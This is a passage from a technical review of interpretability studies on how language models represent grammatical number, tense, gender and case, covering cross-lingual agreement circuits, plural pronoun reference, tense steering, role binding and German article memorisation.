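Target-logit recovery gave lower and more variable correlations among the conjugating languages, but these were still clearly higher than the correlations between a conjugating language and a non-conjugating one. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. Noise could also explain the low correlations with non-conjugating languages. If "talar" is correct after every pronoun, patching has little to restore, so the measured effects may be mostly noise and would not correlate even if the model used the same heads. The correlations among the four non-conjugating languages were also low, which favours the noise explanation because three of them are the closely related Danish, Norwegian and Swedish.

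The English results are more informative. In all six models, English became more similar to the conjugating languages when one of the two forms was third person singular, as with "speak" and "speaks". Noise may explain the low similarity when English has only one form, but it cannot explain why the heads that matter for "speaks" tend to be the same as those that matter for endings in other languages.

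The researchers also examined where the 20 most influential heads for each case attend just before the model writes the last token. In the table, the infinitive's share is the remainder after subtracting the other two shares.

| Languages and measure used to select heads | Pronoun | Infinitive | Rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugating, minimal-pair recovery | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
| Conjugating, target-logit recovery | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
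| Non-conjugating, target-logit recovery | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

Heads in conjugating languages attend more to the pronoun, as expected if they collect its person and number. When two languages shared an influential head, its division of attention was very similar in both, with average scores of 0.928 and 0.926 for the two measures. These scores are less meaningful than they seem, because most attention goes to the rest of the prompt in every case. The last two rows of the table have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though they represent the groups that are supposed to differ.

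Gidi and colleagues studied only attention heads, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models choose a form largely in feed-forward layers, where languages may differ more. Gidi and colleagues also included only cases the model got right, so their results do not show what happens when agreement fails. Their prompts ask for a conjugation instead of using the verb in an ordinary sentence. A model may have seen many conjugation tables in training, and completing one may require different heads from writing "he speaks" in a story.

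### A number signal that crosses languages

An attention head can matter in two languages but send a different signal in each, so a stronger test is to insert the signal from one language into the other. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, did this with English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, whose large vocabulary contains many whole Spanish words. Their sentences put a relative clause between the subject and a form of "be" or "have".

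In both languages, one head in layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb. The direction in which its outputs varied most separated singular subjects from plural ones. A neuron in the next feed-forward layer responds to this signal. It promotes "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when its value is negative.

Adding the English direction to the head's output in singular Spanish sentences made the model prefer plural verbs, and subtracting it in plural sentences had the opposite effect. In one example, the plural verbs "son" and "eran" replaced "era", "es" and "fue" (Spanish for "was" and "is") in the top ten predictions, while most of the other words stayed. The direction therefore changes number without changing the language or the verb. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a similar head. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the English direction reversed the model's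 preference in plural Spanish sentences but only weakened it in singular ones.

Some later neurons are less general. One in layer 17 responds only to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs from several languages other than English, such as Italian "avevano", French "ont" and Portuguese "tenham". Gemma 2B thus seems to use one number signal for both languages and to handle differences between languages later, when it selects a verb form.

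English and Spanish are fairly similar, and the researchers tested only Gemma models. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to four other models and a total of 15 languages across three constructions. For number agreement, they used sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is". They used distributed alignment search to train a direction that would switch the verb in one language, then applied it to the others. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than in the control conditions, which used unrelated words as the answers or applied the direction to a different construction.

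Because the sentences were close translations of one another, the direction might have linked particular words, such as "man" and Italian "uomo", instead of representing number. Boguraev and colleagues therefore also tested the directions with new answers. The directions still worked across languages, which makes such a link unlikely. The trained directions could still work through idle pathways like those Makelov and colleagues described. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's direction is less open to this objection because they took it from the head's ordinary outputs and did not train it to change the verb.

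### Shared neurons and features

Evidence from single neurons looks less favourable to sharing. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) translated Finlayson and colleagues' agreement sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. For each language and sentence structure, they ranked neurons by their effect on the verb and compared the top 30. The overlap between languages was greater than chance for every structure in XGLM, which predicts the next word, but rarely in multilingual BERT. Even in XGLM, languages shared far fewer neurons with each other than structures within a language did, and most agreement neurons were specific to one language.

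English and French could share a direction for grammatical number even if their lists of the top 30 neurons have few in common. Suppose the number signal is identical in both languages and spread equally over a thousand neurons. Each neuron then has about the same effect, so small differences between the English and French sentences decide which 30 rank highest.

A fair comparison therefore requires measuring how much two lists from the same language overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this check on English agreement circuits. Circuits for words of different frequency overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated samples of words in the same frequency band, so most of the apparent difference came from the extraction. In a partial version of this check, Mueller and colleagues replaced their English words with shorter, more common ones, and the lists for the same structure were far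 from identical.

They instead conclude from that result that some of the shared neurons may respond to particular words rather than to agreement. If so, the overlap between languages could also be partly lexical. It was most prominent between English and French, which share many words.

Sparse autoencoder features avoid some of these problems, because a single feature can describe a signal spread over many neurons. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, whose training text was mostly English, and of Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. They also trained a probe for each grammatical category in each language, and found the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

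For some categories, up to half of these features were shared between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, so it does not seem to require a balance of languages in the training text. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the Llama probes' accuracy to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent.

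These figures describe what a probe can read from a sentence. To test whether the model uses the features when it generates text, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they fixed one feature at an unusually high or low value. Changing a single feature for tense, number or gender often changed that property of the translation and seldom affected the other two. For some categories, changing one feature was often not enough, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Features with a strong effect on a probe did not always have a similar effect on the text.

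The tense result is the most relevant of these to how a model writes "walked", because one feature can shift translations in several languages into the past tense. But a past-tense translation may differ from a present-tense one in more than its verb form. The feature could make the model describe a past event, and the model would then produce the tense as it ordinarily does in each language.

### An abstract rule or a shared meaning

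The evidence counts against a procedure that handles only suffixes. The same direction switches between "is" and "are" and between Spanish "es" and "son", and adding or removing "-s" could not produce either change. At least until the last layers, the model must therefore represent number more abstractly than as an English ending. Xia and Kalita approximated plurals with matrices in several languages, but this is weaker evidence on this point because each language could have its own matrix.

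The model could still be applying an abstract rule that copies the subject's grammatical number to the verb in the same way in every language, with separate components then writing "are" or "son". It could equally represent the idea of more than one person or thing and use that to select each language's verb form. Both accounts predict shared components early and language-specific ones later. Both are also compatible with stored forms, since a shared plural signal could just help the model look up "son".

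Gender offers some evidence for a grammatical signal. A noun's gender is often arbitrary and can differ between translations. For example, "bridge" is feminine in German ("die Brücke") and masculine in French ("le pont"). A feature that tracked gender in such nouns could not be tracking their meaning. However, a feature that responds to whether a noun refers to a man or a woman would also be useful in every language with grammatical gender, and Brinkmann and colleagues did not separate these nouns from those with arbitrary gender.

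Boguraev and colleagues' results weakly support the same conclusion. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax, in every construction and at every position they tested. The idea of "more than one" should not depend on syntax, so a purely semantic signal would not obviously explain this pattern. But languages with similar syntax often also have similar vocabulary and scripts, either of which could make transfer easier.

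Cases in which grammar and meaning disagree would better distinguish the two accounts. "My hair" takes a singular verb in English, but Italian "i miei capelli" takes a plural one. If the shared direction represents meaning, it should have much the same value in both languages, but if it represents grammatical number, the values should be opposite. Spanish "usted" has a similar mismatch in person, because it means "you" but takes the same verb form as "he". Repeating Gidi and colleagues' experiment with "usted" could show whether the signal from the influential heads resembles the one for "tú" ("you") or "él" ("he").

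An experimenter could also test the English plural direction in a language without agreement, by adding it while a model reads a Chinese sentence about one doctor. Chinese verbs do not change form to agree with their subjects, but the model might go on to write "他们" ("they") instead of "他" ("he"). That would show that the direction represents the idea of several people as well as the form of a verb.

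## Where inflection depends on meaning

In "the keys are", the form of the noun shows that the verb must be plural. Some subjects have no such form. "Alice and Bob" is plural although each name is singular, "the committee" can take "is" or "are" in British usage, and "the sheep" may be one animal or several. There may also be no earlier verb form that shows which tense to use. A model that reads "Yesterday she" has to infer the past tense from an adverb, and in a story it may have to infer tense from the order of events alone. These cases test semantic composition in the sense of using meaning to assign features such as number and tense.

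### Joined subjects

Most noun phrases take their number from one word, but a phrase joined by "and" has no such word. In *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models*, An, Qian and colleagues (2019) tested whether recurrent networks, five trained on English and four on French, could still determine the number of such a phrase. They compared the probabilities each network assigned to plural and singular verbs after subjects such as "The door and the window".

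When a subject joined two nouns with "and", all five English networks expected a plural verb if the second noun was plural. Only two expected a plural verb after "The doors and the window", and only one did after "The door and the window". That network had trained on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. Another, trained on nearly nine times as much text, did not expect a plural verb after the same phrase.

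An and colleagues concluded that the networks roughly add up the numbers of the two nouns and give the later one more weight:

plural preference = c + a·n₁ + b·n₂

Here n is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, and c is the contribution of "and". With the invented values a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.5, the preference is 3.5 for two plurals, 1.5 for "the door and the windows", −0.5 for "the doors and the window" and −2.5 for two singulars. Most of the English networks showed this pattern. A rule that "and" makes a phrase plural would give a positive result in all four cases, with little difference between them.

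The networks were somewhat sensitive to syntax. Their bias towards a plural verb largely disappeared when the sentence structure showed that the joined nouns were not the subject of the next verb. But *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) suggests that "and" pushed another recurrent network towards plural verbs even where it joined two verbs. This looks more like an association between the word "and" and plural verbs than a count of the people or things in the subject.

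These findings may not apply to transformers. When Africa tested GPT-2 small on names joined by "and", the model usually predicted the plural verb, but he found no set of attention heads that explained this.

### A circuit for plural pronouns

The most detailed causal study of joined entities, *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026), concerns pronouns. It tests models on sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". Either "them" or "her" could come next, so the pronoun the model rates more likely shows whether it treats Mary and her sister as a group. If "bike" replaces "sister", "them" becomes odd because people don't usually wave at bikes.

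They first measured what affects this preference, using 349 prompts that varied in whether the two entities had the same gender, how similar they were in kind, and whether "and" or "with" linked them. For entities of different gender, the table gives the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Entities | Linked by "and" | Linked by "with" |
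|---|---|---|
| Mary, David | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Mary, her brother | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| Mary, her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

Similarity and the linking word both had large effects, as they do in experiments with people. Matching the gender of the two entities raised the preference for the plural by 0.09 after "and" (not significant, p = 0.081) and lowered it by about 0.06 after "with".

The effect of "with" could be grammatical, since "Mary with David" does not join the two names the way "and" would. The difference between "Mary and her brother" and "Mary and her bike" is better evidence that meaning matters, because the two phrases have the same structure.

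Dang and colleagues then patched Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers. They took prompts for which it predicted "them" and inserted activations from a matching prompt with "bike" or "with". The circuit they describe has three groups of attention heads:

- Two pronoun selection heads in layer 23, the only layer whose attention output directly affected the prediction. At the last word, "at", they attend to both "Mary" and "sister" in the plural prompts, but to "Mary" in the bike prompts.
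- Plurality formation heads in earlier layers, of which one in layer 17 had the strongest effect on the selection heads. It attends to all of "Mary and her sister", but only as far as "her" in "Mary and her bike". With "with", it almost ignores the second entity.
- A pronoun interpretation head in layer 13, which links "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary". It accounts for about 25 per cent of the difference in probability.

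Patching what the selection heads look for from the last word had no effect, but patching what they read at "sister" greatly reduced the probability of "them". The model must therefore have stored something at "sister" that makes the plural pronoun likely.

What it stored is less certain. Replacing "sister" with "bike" changes a person into an object, so the patch could remove information about whether one can wave at the second entity rather than a representation of the group. The role of the head in layer 17 is also unclear. Dang and colleagues describe its attention from the last word, but that cannot explain how the head changes what the selection heads read at "sister", because nothing a head writes at the last word can reach an earlier one.

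Dang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium. They also found that the late feed-forward layers strongly affect the pronoun, but did not establish what those layers do.

### How far the pronoun result applies to verbs

A verb and a pronoun can differ in number even when both depend on the same phrase. English requires "Mary and her bike are in the garden", but the models avoid "them" after "Mary and her bike" in the waving sentences. If verb agreement relied on the same signal as the pronoun, Qwen3 should tend to write "Mary and her bike is". Nobody has reported testing this with the plural-reference circuit. An experimenter could make the phrase the subject, patch the circuit's attention heads and measure the effect on "is" and "are". If patching didn't affect the verb, that would suggest that the heads track possible referents rather than grammatical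 number.

An older experiment also suggests that meaning affects pronouns more than verbs. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020), models learned the invented noun "wuz" from a few sentences in which only the meaning showed that it was plural. For example, if "the wuz" made up most of a team, there had to be more than one. This training improved the models' handling of reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", but their verb agreement changed little.

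Some of the sentences were ambiguous about grammatical number, because a singular noun such as "the group" can also refer to people who make up most of a team. But sentences about what each individual did, which a singular group noun would not fit, were better only for teaching the pronouns, not verb agreement. The models had apparently learned that "wuz" referred to several individuals without learning that it took a plural verb.

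### Collective nouns and "sheep"

Meaning can influence whether a collective noun takes a singular or plural verb. According to *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand English, speakers of standard varieties prefer a singular verb when they view the group as a unit and a plural verb when they view it as individuals. For example, the committee is a unit in "The committee was founded in 1990" and a set of individuals in "The committee were arguing with each other."

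No patching or steering study appears to have tested collective nouns, so there is no causal evidence that models choose the verb's number after them by meaning. A model could also choose it by dialect, writing "the team are" after British spellings whatever the team is doing. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep the spelling British and vary only whether the previous sentence is about the group or its members. If patching the hidden state at "team" from one context into the other changed the verb, the model would have stored the interpretation there. The experimenter could then test whether the two states differ along the same direction that distinguishes "key" from "keys".

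"Sheep" would allow a simpler test, because only one verb form is grammatical once the context gives the number of animals. Unlike an ordinary noun, "sheep" has the same input vector in the singular and the plural, so attention would have to supply the number from earlier words. Patching between "The farmer had one animal left. The sheep" and "The farmer had forty animals left. The sheep" could show whether that number then follows the usual route to the verb.

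### Tense from context

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered tense directly and studied it together with aspect, which marks whether an event is complete, in progress or both. "She drove", "she has driven" and "she is driving" differ in tense, aspect or both. On this analysis, English has three tenses and four aspects, which makes twelve combinations.

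They used 1,543 labelled sentences to find a direction for each tense and aspect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. During generation, they changed the state h at the last position before every new token:

h′ = h + α(t − s)

Here t is the direction for the target tense or aspect, s is the direction for the original one, and α sets the strength. When the model generated a sentence freely, there was no original tense or aspect to subtract, so only t was added.

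In that task, steering produced the target tense in 94 per cent of Llama's sentences and 96 per cent of Qwen's, and the target aspect in 66 and 51 per cent, not counting sentences that were broken or repetitive. When the prompt gave examples of repeating a sentence or changing its tense or aspect, the best result was 73 per cent for tense and the worst was 18 per cent for aspect. All these figures are for the best layer and steering strength in each case. To judge the outputs, Klerings and colleagues ran the text through the unsteered model and applied the classifiers they had trained to recognise tense and aspect.

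They also report that the directions for tense and aspect are nearly independent, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. Unrelated directions would give about the same result, since the similarity between two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016 away from zero. The finding supports the view that the model can vary tense without varying aspect, but it doesn't show that training arranged the two directions in a special way.

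The study shows that a tense direction can control whole sentences, but not how the model chooses a tense from context. The directions came from sentences whose verbs already had the relevant tense, and the researchers supplied the feature themselves. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this with their prompts about "now" and "yesterday", but an explicit time word is an easy cue that often occurs with past-tense verbs.

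A harder test would leave out the time word. After "Rome was still a small town. Its people", the model has to continue in the past tense, although no adverb requires it. The earlier verb "was" is still a cue, so the test would also need contexts that indicate the time only through facts, such as a title with a date. If removing the tense direction at "people" made present-tense verbs more likely in every context, the different cues would seem to act through the same representation.

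English also has past-tense forms without past meaning, as in "It's time she went", where she has not gone yet. If the direction represents past time, it should be weak before "went" in this sentence, but if it represents the grammatical past tense, it should be as strong as in "Yesterday she went". The order of events would test aspect in a similar way, because "By the time he arrived, she" should be followed by "had left" if she left before he did.

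### Binding words to roles

Context can determine a feature only if the model keeps track of how the words fit together. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so adding up the vectors for the words would give the same result for both. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that models solve this problem by binding each word, the filler, to a role such as subject or object. They describe the resulting state as a tensor product representation:

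state = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The operation f ⊗ r multiplies every number in the filler vector f by every number in the role vector r, which gives a grid of numbers. W and b then convert the sum of these grids into the model's own format.

Suppose "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a grid with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "dogs chase cats" gives one with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The two sentences now have different grids, although they use the same word and role vectors.

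The researchers test the proposal with a method they call DISCOVER. They choose a set of roles and train vectors for the fillers and roles so that the formula reproduces the model's states as closely as possible. They then replace the model's states with these reproductions and check whether the model still gives the right answer.

The main test of grammar asked GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to turn active sentences into passive ones, statements into questions, and past-tense sentences into the present. The last task, tense reinflection, is the most relevant. English past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" do not show number, so to turn "The detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the doctor" into the present, the model has to identify the subject of each verb. Forming passives requires some of the same information, because the choice of "was" or "were" depends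 on whether the former object is singular or plural. To form a question, the model only had to move a word such as "would".

GPT-OSS was right in at least 94 per cent of cases on each grammar task. With the best set of roles, its average accuracy on the reproduced states was within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task, including those in arithmetic, logic and code. These roles recorded the grammatical positions of the current word and each earlier word. A version that recorded only each state's own word did worse, so the states also contain information about the preceding sentence.

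McCoy and colleagues also used the formula to edit the model's states. To move a word, they subtracted its binding to the old role and added a binding to the new one. GPT-OSS gave the answer for the edited input an average of 90.3 per cent of the time across 31 kinds of edit in all the tasks. In tense reinflection, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked in 98.0 per cent of cases, moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2 per cent and moving a relative clause in 95.8 per cent.

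Moving a relative clause can change the form of its verb. Suppose the model must put "The doctors thanked the pilot who helped the nurse" into the present tense. Without an edit, the clause becomes "who helps the nurse", because it describes the pilot. If the edit moves the clause to the subject, the model should write "The doctors who help the nurse thank the pilot". McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-OSS made changes of this kind, so agreement depended on the structure they had edited, even though the words of the input had not changed.

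To test whether a model might still have treated the edits as changes in word order, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that moved an adjective between the same two word positions but different grammatical positions. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth, and from a phrase modifying the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same change in word position shifts it from the object to a phrase modifying the object. Edits worked at least 94 per cent of the time in the sentence they were calculated for. They usually failed when applied to the other sentence in the pair, though for some relative clauses in the tense task they worked in 39 to 61 per cent of cases. The model's representation seems to be mainly grammatical, with some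 dependence on word order.

The fillers in this study were whole tokens, which limits what it shows about inflection. "Astronaut" and "astronauts" had separate vectors, and the formula did not require them to share a lemma or differ by a plural feature. The reproductions also replaced only the states for the input, so GPT-OSS itself still computed whether to output "helps" or "help".

### Patching with bindings

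In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) asked whether the same formula could explain why activation patching works. Their prompts described an event in the active voice and then in the passive, as in "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should continue with "linguist". They patched activations between prompts with different subjects in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20b.

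Patching was effective at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers, so the subject's identity moves to later tokens much as grammatical number does in agreement. Zhang and McCoy then used the formula to construct patches that replaced one filler in the subject role with another. These patches had almost the same effects as ordinary ones, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models.

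This close match is weaker evidence for binding than it appears. All the sentences had the same structure, and each patch changed only the subject. A patch made from the difference between the average states for "linguist" and "actor" at each position might have worked just as well, without a separate vector for the subject role. Zhang and McCoy's tests with linear probes provide better evidence. Classifiers they built from one shared set of word vectors largely matched trained classifiers at identifying the subject, verb and object, which suggests that a word has a common representation in different roles.

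The patching task doesn't test inflection, however. "Will see" has the same form after any subject, the prompt already contains "seen", and the model only has to supply a noun.

### Symbol manipulation or semantic composition

Role binding is arguably symbol manipulation because the operation is the same for every word. A role works like the variable in Pinker and Prince's account of rules, which any stem can fill. McCoy and colleagues tested this by fitting the formula without certain combinations of word and role. If GPT-OSS stored each combination separately, the formula could not predict the missing ones. It predicted them much better than chance in every task except arithmetic. GPT-OSS was already familiar with the words in those roles, however, so this shows that its representations are systematic, but not that it could handle a combination it had never encountered.

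Role binding can also count as semantic composition. Subject and object roles help determine who did what to whom, which is part of a sentence's meaning, and the word vectors that fill them encode what each word means as well as which word it is. The formula combines these parts into a representation of the whole. But it would do the same if the word vectors were arbitrary labels, so successful binding does not show that the model uses what the words mean.

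The pronoun results show an effect of meaning that roles alone cannot explain. "Sister" and "bike" fill the same role in "Mary and her sister" and "Mary and her bike", but the model predicts different pronouns for the two phrases. A procedure that ignored the content of its symbols would treat the phrases alike, but one that also used a symbol for "person" or "object" could tell them apart. Even this result therefore does not rule out that the model uses symbols.

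McCoy and colleagues take an intermediate position called limitivism, which holds that networks approach a symbol system without fully becoming one. They note that their edits did not always work. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's state at the final full stop. This network was right 71 per cent of the time with the real states and 96 per cent with the formula's cleaner versions. They infer that the real states contain a noisy form of the symbolic structure. But the noise could be useful for something other than reconstructing sentences, such as judging whether two people form a natural group.

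Binding would be more informative about inflection if the formula separated a word's lemma from its number. The formula could then represent "pilots" as the lemma "pilot" in one role and "plural" in another. If replacing only "plural" with "singular" changed "help" to "helps" for nouns left out of the fitting, the model would have a number symbol that it can combine with any noun. The experimenter could then look for the plural symbol in "Mary and her sister", "Mary and her bike" and "the committee". If the model applies a rule for joined subjects, the symbol should be equally strong in the first two. If it derives number from the idea of a group, the symbol should be weaker in "Mary and her bike" than in "Mary and her sister", and it should appear in "the committee" when the context is about the members.

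## Whether grammatical forms are stored case by case

A model with a general symbol for "plural" could inflect any noun, but a model that lacked one could still be right nearly all the time if it had stored enough associations between particular words and forms.

Stored associations can also combine. In German, "the table" is "der Tisch" as a subject but "dem Tisch" after "mit" ("with"). "The lamp" is "die Lampe" as a subject but "der Lampe" after "mit". Suppose a model stores one set of scores for each noun and one for each context, adds the two, and picks the article with the highest total (the numbers are invented):

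| | der | die | dem |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a subject | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| After "mit" | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tisch | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lampe | 2 | 2 | 0 |

For "Tisch" after "mit", the totals are 3 for "der", 0 for "die" and 4 for "dem", so the model correctly writes "dem". It also chooses the correct article for the other three combinations, although it stores no complete phrases and no explicit rule about gender or case.

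Whether this counts as storage depends on the other nouns. If every masculine noun has the same scores as "Tisch", those scores amount to a gender feature, and adding them to the context's scores is a rule. If each noun has its own scores, which depend on how often it appeared with each article in training, the model only approximates a rule and should make more mistakes with rare nouns.

### One German article in several cells

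In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) looked for signs of memorisation in how models choose the German word for "the". The singular article depends on the noun's gender and case. The nominative marks the subject and the accusative marks the direct object. The dative marks the indirect object and nouns after prepositions such as "mit", and the genitive mostly marks possession.

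| Gender | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The table has twelve cells but only six articles. "Der" is used for three cells, the masculine nominative, the feminine dative and the feminine genitive. This overlap, called syncretism, is useful here because two cells can share an article without sharing a gender or a case. All six articles are short, common words, so the difficulty lies in assigning the right gender and case.

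The researchers used GRADIEND, a method that learns how a model's weights would have to change to swap one article for another. They hid the article in sentences from German Wikipedia, then calculated gradients for the correct article and for the one they wanted to swap in. A gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's probability for a given word. They then took the difference between the two gradients.

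A small network then learned to compress the gradient g for the swapped-in article into a single number h between −1 and 1, and to reconstruct the difference from it:

h = tanh(e · g + c)

reconstructed difference = h·d + k

Here e, c, d and k are values the network learns. For the swap between "der" and "die" in the nominative, masculine and feminine sentences get values of h with opposite signs. In sentences from the other ten cells, the researchers used the correct article for both gradients, so the difference was zero and the network learned to keep h near 0 and propose no change. To alter the model, they set h to 1 or −1 and added the reconstructed difference, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's weights. They chose the α that made the new article most likely while keeping at least 99 per cent of the model's performance on text without articles.

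Suppose the update changes "der" to "die" for masculine subjects. Drechsel and colleagues expected a rule-based model either to change only there or to treat masculine nouns as feminine in the other cases too, for example by replacing "dem" with "der" in the dative. If "die" instead became more likely wherever "der" was correct, including before feminine nouns in the dative, they would take this "spill-over" as a sign of memorisation.

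They tested four German models and two multilingual ones, with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters. The table shows, in percentage points, how much this update raised the probability of "die".

| Model | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Text without articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| GBERT | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
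| ModernGBERT | 10.67 | 7.28 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| EuroBERT | 7.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The spill-over into the two feminine cells was statistically significant in every model, but most of the changes were tiny. The feminine dative changed at most about a quarter as much as the trained cell in three models, and about two-thirds as much or more in the other three.

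The opposite update, from "die" to "der", gave clearer evidence. If this update had made the model treat feminine nouns as masculine, "der" should have become less likely in the feminine dative, because the masculine dative article is "dem". But "der" became more likely in every model except Llama. Other changes did follow the grammar, and Drechsel and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a mixture.

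The researchers also compared the 1,000 weights that mattered most to each update. Updates for the same pair of articles shared many of these weights, even when one changed gender and the other changed case. The highest overlap within each group averaged 75 to 90 per cent across the models, compared with 39 per cent in a control group built from four cells with four different articles. The researchers conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations and do not encode the articles strictly by rule.

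### Whether a rule would also spill over

A rule could produce the same spill-over if its last step were shared. Suppose a model works out gender and case correctly, then looks up the article and raises that word's score. The three cells with "der" would all use the same final component, so an update that made it raise the score of "die" instead would affect all three, even though the model had distinguished them up to that point. This could also explain the shared weights, since every update for "der" and "die" has to change the scores of the same two words.

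Training did nothing to prevent this. The small network learned to output no change when given gradients from the other cells' sentences. But the researchers set h themselves when they altered the model, and the new weights then applied to every sentence.

The size of a change in probability also does not show how closely two cells are connected. If an update adds 0.5 to the score of "die" everywhere, the word's probability rises by about 1.3 percentage points where it started at 2 per cent, but by less than 0.1 points where it started at 0.1 per cent. EuroBERT's small changes in the feminine cells could therefore come from the same internal change as the large change in the trained cell.

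If a model stored each case separately, there should be less spill-over, because changing one stored item should leave the others unchanged. The results are evidence against separate storage and also against a rule with separate components for every cell. They are consistent with a model that has shared components for each article, which either a rule or stored associations could control.

Nouns would provide a better test than cells. The experimenter could learn an update from frequent nouns and apply it to rare ones of the same gender. The change should carry over fully if the model uses a gender feature, but not if it stores separate scores for each noun. The experimenter could also introduce an invented noun once, as in "Der Wug schläft" ("The wug is sleeping"), and then prompt the model for the article after "mit". The first sentence shows that "Wug" is masculine, so a rule would give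 "dem", even though the model has only seen the noun with "der".

Drechsel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A single direction of weight change may miss a more distributed rule. Their automatic labels for gender and case were correct in only about 83 per cent of the sentences they checked by hand. GermanGPT-2 and Llama also needed an extra classifier, because these models process text from left to right and the article comes before the noun that determines it.

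### Locating grammar with methods made for facts

In a 2022 study of how models recall facts, Damai Dai and colleagues made a stronger claim about storage. They proposed that a model stores a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" in a few neurons of its feed-forward layers, which they called knowledge neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method for finding these neurons to grammar.

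The search gives each neuron a score by raising its activation gradually from zero to its normal value w and adding up the effect on the probability P of the correct word:

score = w ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ

γ runs from 0 to 1, and P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. The search keeps neurons that score highly on most prompts and adjusts its threshold so that two to five remain.

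Niu and colleagues tested BERT on 1,000 sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". They found one neuron in layer 9 that was especially associated with "these" and "those", and another in layer 10 with "this" and "that". Setting the layer 9 neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely.

This is hardly an independent test for "these" and "those", because the integral above equals P(w) − P(0), the probability the model loses when the neuron is set to zero. The effect on words outside the search is more informative. "Two", "both" and "several" also became less likely, as expected if the neuron carries plural number. But so did "scattered", which often occurs with plurals but doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to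 occur together rather than a grammatical category.

The effect on BERT's choices was small. In the main test, accuracy fell from 100 to 94.8 per cent, and in three related tests it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. Earlier attempts to change facts in this way had succeeded in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons concentrate information but that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

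Niu and colleagues base their larger argument on the similarity between facts and grammar. The search localised both to a similar degree, mostly to neurons in BERT's top layers. If the same method gives similar results for "Ottawa" and "those", finding a neuron for "Ottawa" is poor evidence that the neuron stores a piece of knowledge. They suggest that feed-forward layers instead store "token expression patterns", and that one mechanism may serve both facts and grammar.

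However, similar scores are weak evidence for a single mechanism. On a measure of how consistently the same neurons mattered across prompts, where 1 is perfect consistency, the grammatical agreement tests scored from 0.55 to 0.67. The factual relations scored from 0.21 to 0.87, so the scores of many unrelated tasks could have fallen within the range of the agreement tests.

Causal tracing gave less uniform results. Meng and colleagues had proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall a fact and that attention in later layers copies it to the output. Niu and colleagues found this division hard to see for agreement in GPT-2 XL. For subject–verb agreement, attention mattered most at about layer 25, and the feed-forward layers mattered most later, around layers 30 to 35. They point out that many individual facts do not show the division either, but their average over many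 facts did, so the traces for facts and grammar differed.

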